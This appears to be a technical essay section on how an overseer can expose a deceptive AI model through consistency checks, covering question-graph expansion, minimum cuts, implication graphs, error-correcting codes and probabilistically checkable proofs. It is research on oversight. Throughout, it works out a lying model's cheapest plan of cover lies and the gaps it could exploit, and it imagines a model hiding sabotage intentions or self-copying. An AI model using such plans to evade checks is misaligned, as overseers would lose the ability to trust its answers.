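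When nobody can grade the related answers directly, the overseer can hold repeated debates about the important claim. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, an opponent who follows the rules exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d* per debate, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument and ρ is the largest value of *R* that the rules allow at any level. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, this probability is at least 1 in 64, so 300 debates would expose the claim with a probability above 99%. A human judges one small claim at the end of each debate, so this would take 300 judgments. If every claim splits into 99 parts, checking all the claims at the bottom level would take about 970,000.

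Buhl and colleagues include a targeted check in their safety case. Before anyone uses the agent's research paper, the developers train a "checker" version of the model on questions about that paper, such as whether it contains untrue claims, until training converges. They then hold multiple debates about the paper and use it only if it passes every one. Because questions about this paper now make up much of the checker's training, a lie about it is no longer a negligible part of the average error. Repeating the debates guards against chance errors but not against a lie that the model defends successfully every time.

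More checks also give an honest answer more chances to fail. Zhang and colleagues allow for the possibility that an honest model gives an inadequate reply or that the person checking it makes a mistake. If a true claim has a 99% chance of passing each check, it has only a 64% chance of passing all 44.

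## How densely questions must be linked to expose one lie

Whether different lies need cover lies on the same questions depends on how the relations connect the questions. In a *question graph*, each question is a point, and a link joins two questions if the overseer checks a relation between them. A question can have many links and still be easy to lie about if those links lead only to a small group of questions that the model can falsify together.

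### Counting the violations

Suppose every link is an equivalence or a negation, so the two linked answers must be the same or opposite, and the model's beliefs satisfy every link. Let *S* be the set of questions it answers falsely. A link between two truthful answers holds. So does a link between two false ones, because reversing both answers doesn't change whether they match. A link between a false answer and a truthful one always breaks, so the violated links are exactly those between a question in *S* and one outside it.

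To leave no violations, the model has to give a false answer to every question linked to its lie, directly or through other questions. If the links connect all million questions, it has to give a million false answers, and an ε of 0.1% allows only 1,000. Any set of links connecting all the questions would therefore be enough to expose a lie if the overseer could check every link and honest models never contradicted themselves. In practice the overseer can check only some of the links, and honest models do contradict themselves, so a lie that leaves one or two violations may go unnoticed.

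*Expansion*, written *h*, measures how many violations the overseer can count on. For each group of up to half the questions, divide the number of links leaving the group by the number of questions in it. The smallest result is *h*:

*h* = min |∂*S*| / |*S*|, over all groups with 1 ≤ |*S*| ≤ *N*/2.

*N* is the number of questions in the graph, |*S*| the number in the group, and |∂*S*| the number of links leaving the group. If *h* is 2, any 100 lies produce at least 200 violations. The definition covers only groups of up to half the questions because a model that lied on every question but one would violate only the links to that question.

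Finding *h* exactly is hard for a large graph. Kolesnik and Wormald (2013), in *Lower bounds for the isoperimetric numbers of random regular graphs*, cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete even when no question has more than three links, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. But there is a lower bound that a computer can calculate quickly. Suppose every question has *d* links, and write the graph as a square table with a 1 wherever two questions share a link and a 0 everywhere else. The largest eigenvalue of this table (a factor by which it stretches certain lists of numbers) is *d*. The second largest, λ, shows how close the graph is to falling apart, and equals *d* exactly when the graph consists of separate pieces. Noga Alon and Vitali Milman proved in 1985 that

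*h* ≥ (*d* − λ)/2.

The proof starts by giving every question in *S* the value 1 and every other question the value 0. The squared differences across the links then add up to the number of links leaving *S*. Subtracting the average value, |*S*|/*N*, from every question leaves the differences unchanged, and the squares of the new values add up to |*S*|(1 − |*S*|/*N*). For any values that average zero, the squared differences across the links add up to at least (*d* − λ) times the sum of the squared values. So at least (*d* − λ)|*S*|(1 − |*S*|/*N*) links leave *S*, and the last factor is at least one half when *S* contains no more than half the questions.

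### A ring, a grid, clusters and a random graph

The table compares four graphs of a million questions each. The ring links each question to the one before it and the one after it. The grid has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, with opposite edges joined so that every question has four neighbours. The clusters are 100,000 topics of ten questions each, with every pair of questions on the same topic linked. In the random graph, every question has links to ten others chosen at random.

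| Graph | Links per question | Expansion *h* | Fewest violations that 100 lies can leave | Chance that 10,000 random checks find one of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.000004 | 2 | 2% |
| Grid | 4 | 0.004 | 40 | 18% |
| Separate clusters | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Random graph | 10 | At least about 2.4 | Between about 630 and 802 | About 72% or more |

On the ring, a model that falsifies an unbroken block of questions leaves one violation at each end, whether the block contains 100 questions or half a million. On the grid, 100 lies leave the fewest violations when they form a ten-by-ten square, with ten violations along each side. In the clusters, the model can falsify ten whole topics and leave no violations, even though each question has more than twice as many links as on the grid.

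Joel Friedman proved that λ for the random graph is almost always at most 2√(*d* − 1), plus a margin that can be as small as you like if the graph is large enough. With ten links per question, λ is therefore at most about 6, *h* is at least about 2, and 100 lies leave at least about 200 violations. This bound is too low for 100 lies because it also has to hold for groups as large as half a million questions. Kolesnik and Wormald instead estimated how many groups with few outgoing links a random graph would contain, and found the number of links per question below which there are almost certainly no such groups. Their method gives at least 2.43 outgoing links per question for groups of up to half the graph, and at least about 6.3 for groups of up to 1% of it, so 100 lies leave at least about 630 violations.

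Scattering the lies would leave about 1,000 violations, and the model can't do much better than that. The 100 questions have 1,000 link ends in total. If the model picks questions that form a connected group, at least 99 links join two questions in the group. Those links account for at least 198 of the ends, which leaves at most 802 violations.

The number of links per question affects expansion less than where the links go. *On Expansion of Random Regular Graphs* (Manurangsi, 2026) proves that a large random graph with four links per question almost certainly has an expansion of at least 0.489, more than 100 times that of the grid, which also has four. The figure is 1.120 with six links and 1.813 with eight. Each extra link adds more than the one before. In Kolesnik and Wormald's results, the guaranteed expansion is about 24% of the number of links when each question has ten, and about 42%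 when each has 100. That percentage can't rise much above 50%, because if you pick half the questions at random, about half of their links lead to the other half.

An overseer can't make the graph random, because logic determines which questions are related. Proof systems in complexity theory avoid this problem by adding artificial questions whose links are known to expand well. Ordinary questions are more likely to form clusters, with only a few links between clusters. If 100 questions about a software package have dozens of links to each other and three to anything else, the model can lie about all 100 while violating only three consistency checks.

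### How likely a random check is to find a lie

Good expansion makes cover lies counterproductive. On the random graph, an isolated lie breaks ten links. If the model also lies about a neighbouring question, it repairs the link between the two but usually breaks nine others, for a total of 18. Further lies can never bring the total below ten if the model can give at most 1,000 false answers. In a cluster of ten questions, the number of broken links also rises at first, from nine with one lie to 16 with two and 25 with five, but it falls to zero if the model lies about all ten. On a graph with good expansion, a model would therefore do best to tell a single lie and leave it uncovered, which works only if nobody checks the broken links.

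That hope may be justified. Suppose the graph has *L* links and the overseer makes *t* checks, each on a link chosen at random. Each check misses a lie on a question with *d* links with probability 1 − *d*/*L*, so the chance that at least one check touches the lie is

1 − (1 − *d*/*L*)^*t*.

The random graph has five million links. With 10,000 checks, the chance of touching an isolated lie is about 2%, and the overseer would need about 2.3 million checks to raise it to 99%. The chance is also 2% on the other three graphs. When every question has the same number of links, *L* is *Nd*/2, so *d*/*L* is 2/*N*. Doubling the links on every question doubles both the number that would expose a lie and the number the overseer has to search. Extra links make a lie easier to catch only if its question has more links than the others. If a question had 100 links and the graph still had five million, 10,000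 checks would have an 18% chance of touching a lie there.

Random consistency checks are slightly better at finding a single lie than looking up the same number of random answers, because each check involves two questions. They also don't require the overseer to know any true answers. But they still don't reliably find a rare lie. Expansion helps once the model has told many lies, as the last column of the table shows.

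The overseer can do much better by starting from the question that matters. Checking all ten of its links is certain to expose an isolated lie. If the model has lied about the neighbours too, the overseer can keep following links outward until the checks connect 1,001 questions, which takes as few as 1,000 links. A model that can give only 1,000 false answers must have answered at least one of those questions truthfully, so at least one check must fail. This works on any connected graph, even the ring, provided that the model answers as it did in training. It fails on the clusters, where the overseer runs out of links after ten questions. On a ring, however, the search might find only one violation, which could easily be an honest mistake. Expansion helps a targeted check by letting the overseer find many violations close to the lie.

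### The liar's cheapest plan

Suppose the overseer also has some *anchor questions*, whose true answers the overseer can establish without trusting the model. The model can't lie about those without being caught. To lie about a target question, it must choose a set of false answers that includes the target but no anchors, and its best choice is the set with the fewest links to questions outside it. Computer scientists call this a *minimum cut*, the smallest number of links whose removal would separate the target from every anchor.

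Suppose the question of whether a function sends user data has six links to other questions about the package, but only two links connect the whole group to anything the overseer can establish, such as a log of network traffic. If the model lied only about that question, it would break six links, but if it falsified every answer in the group, it would break only two.

The minimum cut equals the largest number of paths from the target to the anchors that share no links, by the max-flow min-cut theorem. Each path begins at a false answer and ends at a true one, so at least one link along it must break. Since the paths share no links, each needs its own violation. The theorem also guarantees that the liar has a plan that breaks no more than one link per path.

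The model therefore never has to break more links than the target question has, however many anchors there are. It also never has to break more links than the anchors have in total, because it could falsify everything except the anchors. With a single anchor, the minimum is two broken links on the ring and four on the grid. In the clusters it is nine if the anchor is on the same topic as the target and zero otherwise, so the overseer would need an anchor for each of the 100,000 topics. On the random graph the minimum is ten, the most possible. Any group of five or more questions, up to half the graph, has at least 12 links leaving it, and smaller groups have at least ten, so the model can't break fewer links by falsifying other answers along with the target.

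Paths that share no links can still pass through the same question. If five paths pass through a question about the firewall, an honest mistake there could explain all five violations, so they wouldn't be independent evidence of a lie.

Unlike expansion, a minimum cut is easy to compute, even on graphs with millions of links, so a liar can find the plan with the smallest penalty for any lie. The liar can also account for the risk that a judge marks false answers wrong by linking each question to the anchors with a weight equal to the expected penalty for falsifying it. But the overseer can run the same calculation in advance to see which important questions have few paths to an anchor, then look for more relations involving those questions.

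### One-way links

This calculation assumes that every relation works in both directions, but most useful ones are implications, which work in only one. Suppose the true answer to every question is yes. A model that falsely denies the target then violates only the implications that point towards it. The minimum number of violations is the number of separate paths that start at an anchor and follow the implications forward to the target. If all the implications run the other way, from the target to things the overseer can check, the model can lie without violating any. For example, it can deny that a function sends data while admitting that it opens a network connection. If each of the target's ten links is an implication whose direction is random, only five will point towards the target on average.

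Two false answers can also violate an implication between them. Suppose George is a criminal but not a mass murderer. The model can say that he isn't a criminal, or that he is a mass murderer, without breaking the rule that mass murderers are criminals. If it says both, it breaks the rule. So with one-way links, the number of violations depends on the true answers as well as on which answers are false, and an overseer who doesn't know the true answers can't work out beforehand how many violations a lie will cause.

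For some questions, a lie breaks no implication. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) merges a language model's equivalent answers to the same query, then graphs the implications among the answers that remain. It proves that this graph has no cycles, because answers in a cycle would all imply one another and so would already have been merged. A finite graph without cycles always has at least one claim that no other claim implies. If that claim is true, the model can deny it without breaking any implication. There is also at least one claim that implies none of the others, and if that one is false, the model can assert it without breaking any implication.

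Relations between three or more questions are weaker still. When a question is decomposed into parts, a model that lies about the whole needs to deny only one part to stay consistent. A graph that linked each part separately to the whole would therefore overstate how many more lies the model has to tell.

### Relations in real sets of questions

Several research groups have built graphs of related claims, mostly to make language models more accurate or to study how consistent the models' answers are with one another. These graphs therefore give only a rough idea of what an overseer would have to work with.

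Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) took the relations in *BeliefBank* from ConceptNet and WordNet, existing databases of general knowledge and word meanings. They collected 2,612 rules about animals and plants, of which 1,836 were implications, such as that a dog has a tail, and the rest were mutual exclusions, such as that a bird is not a fish. Applying the rules to 85 kinds of animal and plant produced 12,525 statements labelled true or false. Each rule connects only statements about the same animal or plant, so a lie about poodles would never require a lie about swallows. The graph therefore consists of at least 85 separate pieces, with about 147 statements for each kind, and its expansion is zero.

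Even within one group of linked questions, a lie may not spread far. If the rule is that dogs have tails, a model that denies a poodle has a tail must also deny that the poodle is a dog, but it can still call the poodle a mammal. Many of the rules also have exceptions, as the researchers acknowledge, so breaking one wouldn't prove that either answer was false.

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes a later system, REFLEX, in which the language model writes the rules itself. The system prompts the model to explain why each possible answer to a question might be true. For the answer that giraffes give live birth, the model might generate the statements that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. The system then checks whether the model rates each statement as true and whether the statements imply the answer, and repeats the process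 for each new statement. It also adds the negation of every statement. The resulting graphs averaged more than 350 nodes and 80 constraints per question.

The two-way negation rules mattered most. A solver flipped answers between true and false to remove contradictions with the smallest total penalty. With all the rules in place, 96.1% of the applicable implications held afterwards. That figure fell to 90.4% without the negation rules and to 93.8% without the implications. A liar could use the same kind of solver to choose cover lies, with the original lie held fixed.

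An overseer has good reason not to let a suspect model write its own rules. The researchers examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong and attributed about 30% of the errors at least partly to missing rules. When asked which organ a human can't survive losing, the system chose a lung over the liver because it had never generated the rule that a person with two lungs can live without one. That omission was accidental, but a lying model could leave out a rule on purpose, or deny that the premises imply the conclusion. Either would remove a link from the graph before the overseer could check it. A second model that the overseer trusts could write the rules instead, if it knows enough about the subject.

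*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) reports far denser graphs, built by another method. The researchers changed a small language model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) to reverse one of its answers, then drew a link from that answer to every other answer that changed as a result. One graph had 10,444 statements and 1.88 million links, or about 180 outgoing links per statement. Another had 8,642 statements and 9.71 million links, or more than 1,100 per statement. The links weren't logical relations, and when the researchers inspected parts of the graphs, which answers changed after an edit looked essentially random. An overseer couldn't use these links to expose a lie, because that requires knowing how the two linked answers should be related.

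Graphs built from real texts are much sparser. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports on 292 cause-and-effect graphs with a total of 7,297 points. The average point had about three links, 18.8% had only one, and 31.1% had two. These are causal links, which are looser than logical ones, and a text doesn't mention every connection between its topics. But if logical relations were equally sparse, a lie about any one of roughly half the questions would cause only one or two violations, even if every link worked in both directions and led to an anchor.

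Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, give some idea of how often separate events are logically related. Traders have a financial reason to look for such relations, because prices that violate one can offer a guaranteed profit. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) used a language model to classify pairs of markets and found 40,057 independent pairs and 1,576 dependent ones, or just under 4%. Of 374 pairs the researchers checked by hand, only 13 met their strict definition of a combination that can yield such a profit. Most of the others either had a weaker connection, such as that between the winner of a swing state and the winner of the election, or were pairs the language model had confused.

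Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets*, also had a language model propose relations, here between markets on the exchange Kalshi. They compared the proposals with market prices, which weren't in the text the model worked from, and found that the relations it rated as stronger matched the prices better. An overseer could similarly use outside data to test whoever generates the relations. But many of the Kalshi relations are economic, so they make some combinations of answers unlikely without ruling any out.

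### Questions with few links

The best-connected questions are probably those in mathematics and software, where a claim can be derived from others in many ways and a computer can check some claims directly. Questions about a single past event often have few connections. If two people had an unrecorded conversation, their accounts may be the only evidence of what they said, and everything else would look the same whichever account was true.

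The overseer can sometimes add links before an event happens. For example, developers can log every command, network connection and file change an AI agent makes on a computer, and keep the logs where the agent can't alter them. The overseer could then check the agent's account of what it did against several separate records, but might have no record that would expose a lie about why it did it.

Private intentions are the hardest case. Suppose an overseer asks a model whether it would sabotage a project if nobody were watching. The overseer can reword the question, negate it or ask about particular kinds of sabotage, and a lying model will need a matching lie for each. But the overseer can't verify any of these answers or link them to one it can verify, so the model can lie in all of them without creating an inconsistency.

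Joining the question with "and" to a known fact, such as "Paris is the capital of France", doesn't create a path either. The combined question has the same answer as the original, so the model can lie about it along with the rest.

An overseer might find evidence that follows from a model's intention, but that evidence usually doesn't imply the intention. A model that planned to copy itself to another server might first have to look up the server's address, but it could admit the search and say it was checking a configuration file. To catch the lie, the overseer would need to establish something that does imply the intention, such as a written plan that the model had no innocent reason to produce.

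## Error-correcting codes in which a false answer cannot stand alone

An *error-correcting code* turns a message into a longer string of symbols, so that a receiver can notice or repair damage to some of them. NASA used one in 1971 to receive photographs of Mars from the Mariner 9 probe. The designer of a code chooses how its symbols are related, whereas an overseer who checks ordinary questions has to work with whatever relations already exist between them. If we treat each symbol as the answer to a question, codes show how far a lie would have to spread if somebody designed the questions to make it spread.

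A *codeword* is a string that obeys all the code's rules, which here means a full set of answers that breaks no relation. The *distance* between two strings is the share of positions where they differ, and the distance of a code is the smallest distance between any two of its codewords. If the true answers form a codeword, a liar who wants to break no relation has to give a different codeword, so the share of false answers must be at least the code's distance. A *local test* reads a few symbols, usually at random positions, and rejects the string if they break a rule, so it never rejects a codeword.

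### Ten functions and 1,024 questions

Suppose the software package has ten functions, and only function 2 sends out user data. The overseer can pick any list of functions and ask whether an odd number of them send out user data. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible lists, counting the empty one. The true answers to all 1,024 questions form a codeword of the *Hadamard code*.

To write this as mathematics, let *x* be a string of ten bits, with a 1 for every function on the list, and let *a* be another string with a 1 for every function that sends data. Let 1 stand for "odd" and 0 for "even". The true answer is then

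*f*(*x*) = *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a*₁₀*x*₁₀,

where 1 + 1 = 0. A function of this form is *linear*. Adding two strings gives the list of functions that appear on exactly one of the two original lists, and every linear function satisfies

*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*).

For example, the answer for functions 2 and 5 and the answer for functions 5 and 9 together determine the answer for functions 2 and 9, because function 5 appears in both and cancels. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proposed a test, now known as the BLR test, that picks *x* and *y* at random and checks this equation. In *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues call it the first test of its kind.

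Only a linear *f* passes every BLR test. Any longer list can be built up one function at a time using the equation, so the answers for the ten single functions determine the answers for all longer lists. The empty list must get the answer "even", because *f*(0) + *f*(0) = *f*(0). A consistent liar's answers must therefore match one of the 1,024 possible sets of functions that send data.

Any two of these stories disagree on exactly 512 lists. At least one function is guilty in one story and innocent in the other. Each list without that function can be paired with the same list plus the function, which makes 512 pairs. Adding the function switches the answer between odd and even in the first story but not in the second, so the stories disagree on exactly one list in each pair.

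If the model says that no function sends data, it has to answer falsely for all 512 lists that include function 2. If it blames function 5 instead, it can answer truthfully for lists that include both functions, but it has to lie about the 512 lists that include only one of them. As with the cover sets described earlier, the model can choose among false stories, but here every story requires 512 false answers. If all 1,024 questions are equally likely, any ε below 50% rules out a lie that breaks no relation.

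Relations between three questions looked weak earlier because a liar could repair a broken one by falsifying one more answer. The liar can still do that in this code, but every answer appears in about 500 other relations, so each repair breaks many more relations.

### Random and aimed tests

The model can also change one answer and leave the violations in place. Suppose it lies only when the overseer asks about function 2 by itself. The test then fails for 3,066 of the 1,048,576 ways to pick *x* and *y*, or about 3 in 1,024. The false answer can appear in any of the three positions in the equation. Each position has 1,024 pairs, but in two of them the false answer appears twice and cancels itself out.

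An overseer who picked tests at random would need 1,573 of them for a 99% chance of finding this lie, which is more than the number of questions. With 20 functions there would be about a million questions, and each random test would have about a three-in-a-million chance of finding a lone lie.

An overseer who cares about function 2 can instead fix *x* as the list containing only function 2 and pick just *y* at random. If the answer for *x* is a lone lie, this aimed test fails for 1,022 of the 1,024 choices of *y*. The overseer can skip the other two, the empty list and *x* itself, so one aimed test is certain to expose the lie.

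The model might falsify some of the related answers to protect itself. Goldreich (2016) explains in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing* why this doesn't help much. The overseer can use the equation to work out the answer for *x* from the answers for *y* and *x* + *y*. When *y* is chosen at random, *y* and *x* + *y* are each equally likely to be any of the 1,024 lists. If the model answers a share ε of all the questions falsely, each of the two answers is false with probability ε, so the overseer gets the true answer with probability at least 1 − 2ε. With 51 false answers, about 5% of the total, an aimed test still exposes the lie at least 90% of the time.

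If fewer than 256 answers are false, the overseer can also recover the true answer for any *x* by majority vote, because more than half the choices of *y* give it. Goldreich calls this *self-correction*, and notes that theorists use it to reduce worst-case problems to average-case ones. The argument from consistency needs the same step, because training limits only the share of false answers. Self-correction turns that limit into a guarantee for every question, including one that the liar picked in advance.

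The check works only while both conditions hold. If the model falsified more than 256 of the 512 answers that separate the truth from a false story, its answers would be closer to the false story than to the truth, and the vote could confirm the lie. The model also has to give the same answer for *y* whatever else the overseer asks. If it could tell which list the overseer was interested in, it could adjust the other two answers to fit.

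### What a low failure rate shows

A code is *locally testable* if it has a test that reads a fixed number of symbols, however long the string is, and that rejects strings in proportion to how far they are from the code. Dinur, Evra and colleagues (2021), in *Locally Testable Codes with constant rate, distance, and locality*, write this as

Pr[reject] ≥ κ · dist(*f*, *C*),

where dist(*f*, *C*) is the distance from the string *f* to the nearest codeword, and κ is a positive constant. For the BLR test on bits, Bellare and colleagues proved that κ can be 1. So if a set of answers fails 2% of random tests, changing at most 2% of the answers would make them all consistent.

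The guarantee is weaker for some other kinds of answer. Bellare and colleagues describe an example by their co-author Don Coppersmith, which can be shown on a 12-hour clock. Suppose the model should report each number on the clock but rounds it to the nearest multiple of three. Eight of its twelve answers are then false, and no other linear function fits the answers better. The rounded numbers still add up correctly unless both were rounded in the same direction, as when 1 and 4 become 0 and 3 while their sum, 5, becomes 6. This happens in only two ninths of all pairs, so a systematic distortion can make two thirds of the answers false and still pass seven ninths of the tests.

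The property guarantees very little when only one symbol is false. One false symbol in a million puts the string at a distance of one millionth from the code, so the formula ensures only that a random test will reject it with probability at least κ divided by a million. A better test can't change this much if each rule involves few symbols and each symbol appears in few rules, because a few false symbols can then break only a few rules. Panteleev and Kalachev (2021) point out in *Asymptotically Good Quantum and Locally Testable Classical LDPC Codes* that under these conditions the rejection rate can't grow faster than in proportion to the distance.

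A low failure rate therefore shows that most of the answers match some consistent story, but the story may still be false, and any particular answer may not match it.

### Codes with fewer questions

The Hadamard code needs far too many questions. Each extra function doubles the number, so 50 functions would need about a quadrillion. Coding theorists measure this by the *rate*, the length of the original message divided by the length of the codeword. The rate is about 1% for 10 functions and 0.002% for 20.

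In his 1990s PhD thesis, Daniel Spielman imagined a checker that would read a few bits of a received signal and ask for a new copy if there were too many errors to correct. He found that the rate of every known code with such a checker approached zero as the message got longer. Dinur and colleagues recount that experts went back and forth for years on whether a code could have a constant rate, a constant distance and a test that reads a constant number of symbols.

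Choosing the rules at random very probably gives a code with a good rate and distance, but testing that code means reading a number of symbols proportional to its length. In their shorter account, *Good Locally Testable Codes* (2022), Dinur and colleagues give this as part of the reason the problem was hard.

Expansion, which made the random question graph useful, also doesn't ensure that a string far from every codeword breaks many rules. In the *expander codes* of Michael Sipser and Spielman, each bit sits on a link of a graph with good expansion, and the bits on the links at each point must form a codeword of a small code. These codes have constant rate and distance. But their rules can be independent, so a string can be far from every codeword and still break only one rule. A test that samples a few rules will almost certainly miss the broken one.

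A chain of equivalent questions has the same weakness, since a model that falsifies every answer after a certain link breaks only that link. On the ring described earlier, a model can't break just one link, because if all the others hold, the last must hold too. Codes with good local tests need many such dependencies between their rules, so that breaking any rule also breaks others.

One way to build such a code is to arrange the bits in a table and require every row and every column to contain an even number of 1s. The row totals and the column totals add up to the same number, so if an odd number of rows break the rule, an odd number of columns must break it too. This means there can never be exactly one violation.

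Dinur and colleagues joined many tables of this kind. They started with a *group*, a set of elements that can be multiplied, where the order of multiplication may matter. Multiplying an element *g* by *a* on the left and by *b* on the right gives *agb*, whichever multiplication comes first. The four elements *g*, *ag*, *gb* and *agb* therefore form the corners of a square, and each square carries one bit of the codeword. The squares that meet at a corner form a table, with a row for each choice of *a* and a column for each choice of *b*. Every row must be a codeword of one small code, and every column a codeword of another.

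The test picks a random corner and checks its table. Since each square has four corners, each bit belongs to four tables, and the expansion of the graph extends the consistency of the small tables to the whole string. If both small codes have a rate of 90%, the whole code has a rate of at least 60%. The construction can reach any rate below 100%, but as the rate rises, the distance and κ get smaller and the test must read more bits.

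Panteleev and Kalachev independently proved a similar result at about the same time, for rates below one half. Later work has extended both results. In *Asymptotically Good Quantum Locally Testable Codes*, Gay and Jeronimo (2026) credit Uriya First and Tali Kaufman with good codes whose tests read only two symbols. Gay and Jeronimo also constructed quantum codes with constant rate, distance and number of queries, which had been an open problem.

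### Protecting one answer

Even these codes only guarantee that a random test will detect when many symbols are wrong. An overseer who needs one particular answer wants a *local decoder*, which takes the position of a message bit and computes that bit from a few symbols of the codeword. Self-correction does this for the Hadamard code with two queries. For any fixed number of queries above two, the best known codes are much shorter, but their length still grows faster than any power of the message length.

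In 2004, Eli Ben-Sasson, Oded Goldreich and three colleagues proposed a weaker requirement, *relaxed local decoding*, which lets the decoder report an error instead of returning a bit. The decoder must always return the right bit from an undamaged string. If no more than a fixed share of the string is damaged, the decoder must, with probability at least 2/3 for every bit, either return the right value or report an error. The overseer can raise that probability by running the decoder several times and accepting a bit only if every run returns the same value. With five runs, the chance of accepting a false bit is at most 1 in 243.

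This is close to what an overseer needs before acting on an answer. A liar might still block the right answer, but would rarely get a false one accepted.

*On the relaxed LDC of BGHSV* (Goldreich, 2024) explains the 2004 construction. In its simplest version, the string has three parts of equal length. The first contains many copies of an ordinary codeword for the whole message, and the second contains many copies of the message itself. The third contains a separate proof for each bit that its value agrees with the codeword, which the decoder can check by reading only a few symbols. The decoder compares random copies in the first part, reads the bit from a random copy in the second, and checks the proof. If somebody has changed every copy of one bit, the proof check will probably fail, because making the codeword match would require changing too much of the string.

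These codes have length about *k* to the power 1 + *O*(1/*q*), where *k* is the number of bits in the message, *q* is the number of queries the decoder makes, and *O*(1/*q*) is at most a constant divided by *q*. If the exponent were 1.1, a million facts would need about four million answers, ignoring constant factors. But with only two queries, the option of reporting an error hardly helps. Block, Blocki and colleagues proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for 2-query Relaxed Locally Decodable Codes* (2026) that the length must grow exponentially in that case, as it does for the Hadamard code.

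Protecting every symbol is also harder than testing the whole string. With a constant rate, a test can read the same number of symbols however long the string is, but a relaxed decoder for a linear code needs at least on the order of log *k* / log log *k* queries, as Goldberg, Gur and Saraogi (2025) proved in *Nearly Tight Lower Bounds for Relaxed Locally Decodable Codes via Robust Daisies*.

Kumar and Mon (2024), in *Relaxed Local Correctability from Local Testing*, came fairly close to this limit by applying local tests to smaller and smaller parts of the string. In Cohen and Yankovitz's later version (*Asymptotically-Good RLCCs with (log n)^(2+o(1)) Queries*, 2024), the whole string is a codeword, and so is each half, each quarter and so on. Suppose at most 1% of a million answers are false, and the overseer has tests that reliably notice when between 1% and 2% of a block is false. At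 worst, all 10,000 false answers are in the half that contains the important question, making up 2% of that half. The overseer tests that half, and if it passes, probably at most 1% of it is false, so the overseer moves on to the quarter that contains the question. If every test passes, the block has about 61 answers after 14 halvings. One percent of that is less than one answer, so the important answer must be true. If any test fails, the overseer reports an error.

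Kumar and Mon's method needs about (log *n*)^69 queries for a string of length *n*, although they did not try to reduce the exponent. For a million symbols, that would be a 90-digit number. Cohen and Yankovitz reduced the exponent to about 2, which would mean about 400 queries, but at this length factors the formula leaves out could make the real number much larger.

Expander codes fail only on strings that are far from every codeword. Near a codeword, at least half of the rules that involve any of the false symbols involve exactly one of them, and such a rule has to break. If training already keeps a model's false answers rare, its overseer might therefore manage without the harder codes, because the strings that defeat expander codes contain more false answers than the model would give.

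### Could ordinary questions form a code?

An overseer could ask about odd and even numbers of functions in any software package, or of true statements on any subject. A lie about one fact would then make the answers to half of the possible questions false, however many facts there were. This would avoid the earlier problem that each separate topic takes up a tiny share of training.

The same questions also multiply honest mistakes. Suppose a model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being sincerely mistaken about each function, and the overseer asks about a list of 1,000 functions. The model answers incorrectly whenever it is mistaken about an odd number of them, which happens about 43% of the time. Its answers would still pass every BLR test, because they all follow from the same mistaken beliefs. But even if the model always reported its beliefs honestly, its error rate on such questions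 would be far above an ε of 0.1%.

Other codes also need long questions of this kind. Suppose there are a million facts, any combination of which could be true, and changing any one fact changes more than 0.1% of the answers. Counting these changes by question instead of by fact shows that the average answer must depend on more than 1,000 facts, meaning that changing any one of them would reverse it. By comparison, whether a function sends user data might depend on a few dozen lines of code. If the average question depended on 20 facts, changing a fact would on average falsify only 20 answers in a million, so a model could give every false answer needed to cover a typical lie and still have an error rate one-fiftieth of an ε of 0.1%.

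## Probabilistically checkable proofs and the amplification of a single error

A *probabilistically checkable proof* lets a verifier check an argument by reading only a few randomly chosen places in it, much as a code with a good local test does for a string. The prover writes the proof of a claim in a special format. If the claim is false, the proof must contain errors in so many places that the verifier will probably find one.

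Suppose a model claims that the software package sends nothing to an outside server when it runs on a test phone. The overseer has the code, so the model could prove the claim with a record of every step of the run. If the claim is false, at least one step in the record must be wrong, but spot checks would probably miss a single wrong step among a million. If the model has to write the record as a probabilistically checkable proof, the overseer can read a fixed number of bits and reject a false claim with probability at least one half, whatever the model wrote. Seven such checks leave less than a 1% chance of accepting a false claim, even if the run takes a billion steps.

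The prover can have unlimited computing power, while the verifier has little. Both agree on the claim in advance. *Probabilistically checkable proofs for the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2026) explains that the verifier can't use the proof's contents to decide which bits to read.

The *PCP theorem* covers every claim that has an ordinary proof which a computer can check efficiently. If the ordinary proof has length *n*, there is a format in which:

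- the new proof is no longer than some fixed power of *n*;
- the verifier tosses a number of coins proportional to log *n* and reads a constant number of bits;
- the verifier always accepts a correctly written proof of a true claim;
- the verifier rejects any supposed proof of a false claim with probability at least one half.

Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy proved the theorem in the early 1990s, using mainly algebraic methods. The prover treats the values in the ordinary proof as points on a polynomial, then writes down the polynomial's values at many other points. For example, 11 numbers determine a polynomial of degree at most 10. If the prover does arithmetic modulo the prime 1,009, the polynomial has 1,009 values, one for each possible input. Two different polynomials of this kind agree on at most ten inputs, so changing one of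 the 11 numbers changes 999 of the 1,009 values.

The full proof was long and hard to teach. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) gives the instructions for the verifier and for an honest prover in about a page each. The method also exists as a Python program and as a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

### A map with one bad border

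Irit Dinur's *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (2005) gives a very different proof, which spreads an error gradually. It starts from a *constraint graph*, a question graph where each link has its own rule about the two answers it joins. For example, the points could be countries on a map and the links their shared borders, with the rule that neighbours must have different colours. The prover claims that three colours are enough.

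Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border each other, so three colours can't be enough for any map that includes them. But a prover who claims otherwise may have to get only one border wrong, for instance by making Belgium and Luxembourg both green. If the map has 1,000 borders, that breaks one rule in 1,000. Dinur's *unsat value* is the smallest share of rules that any set of answers must break, so here it is 1/1,000. If three colours were enough, it would be zero. Each round of Dinur's method turns the graph into a larger one and at least doubles the unsat value, up to a fixed limit, but leaves a value of zero unchanged.

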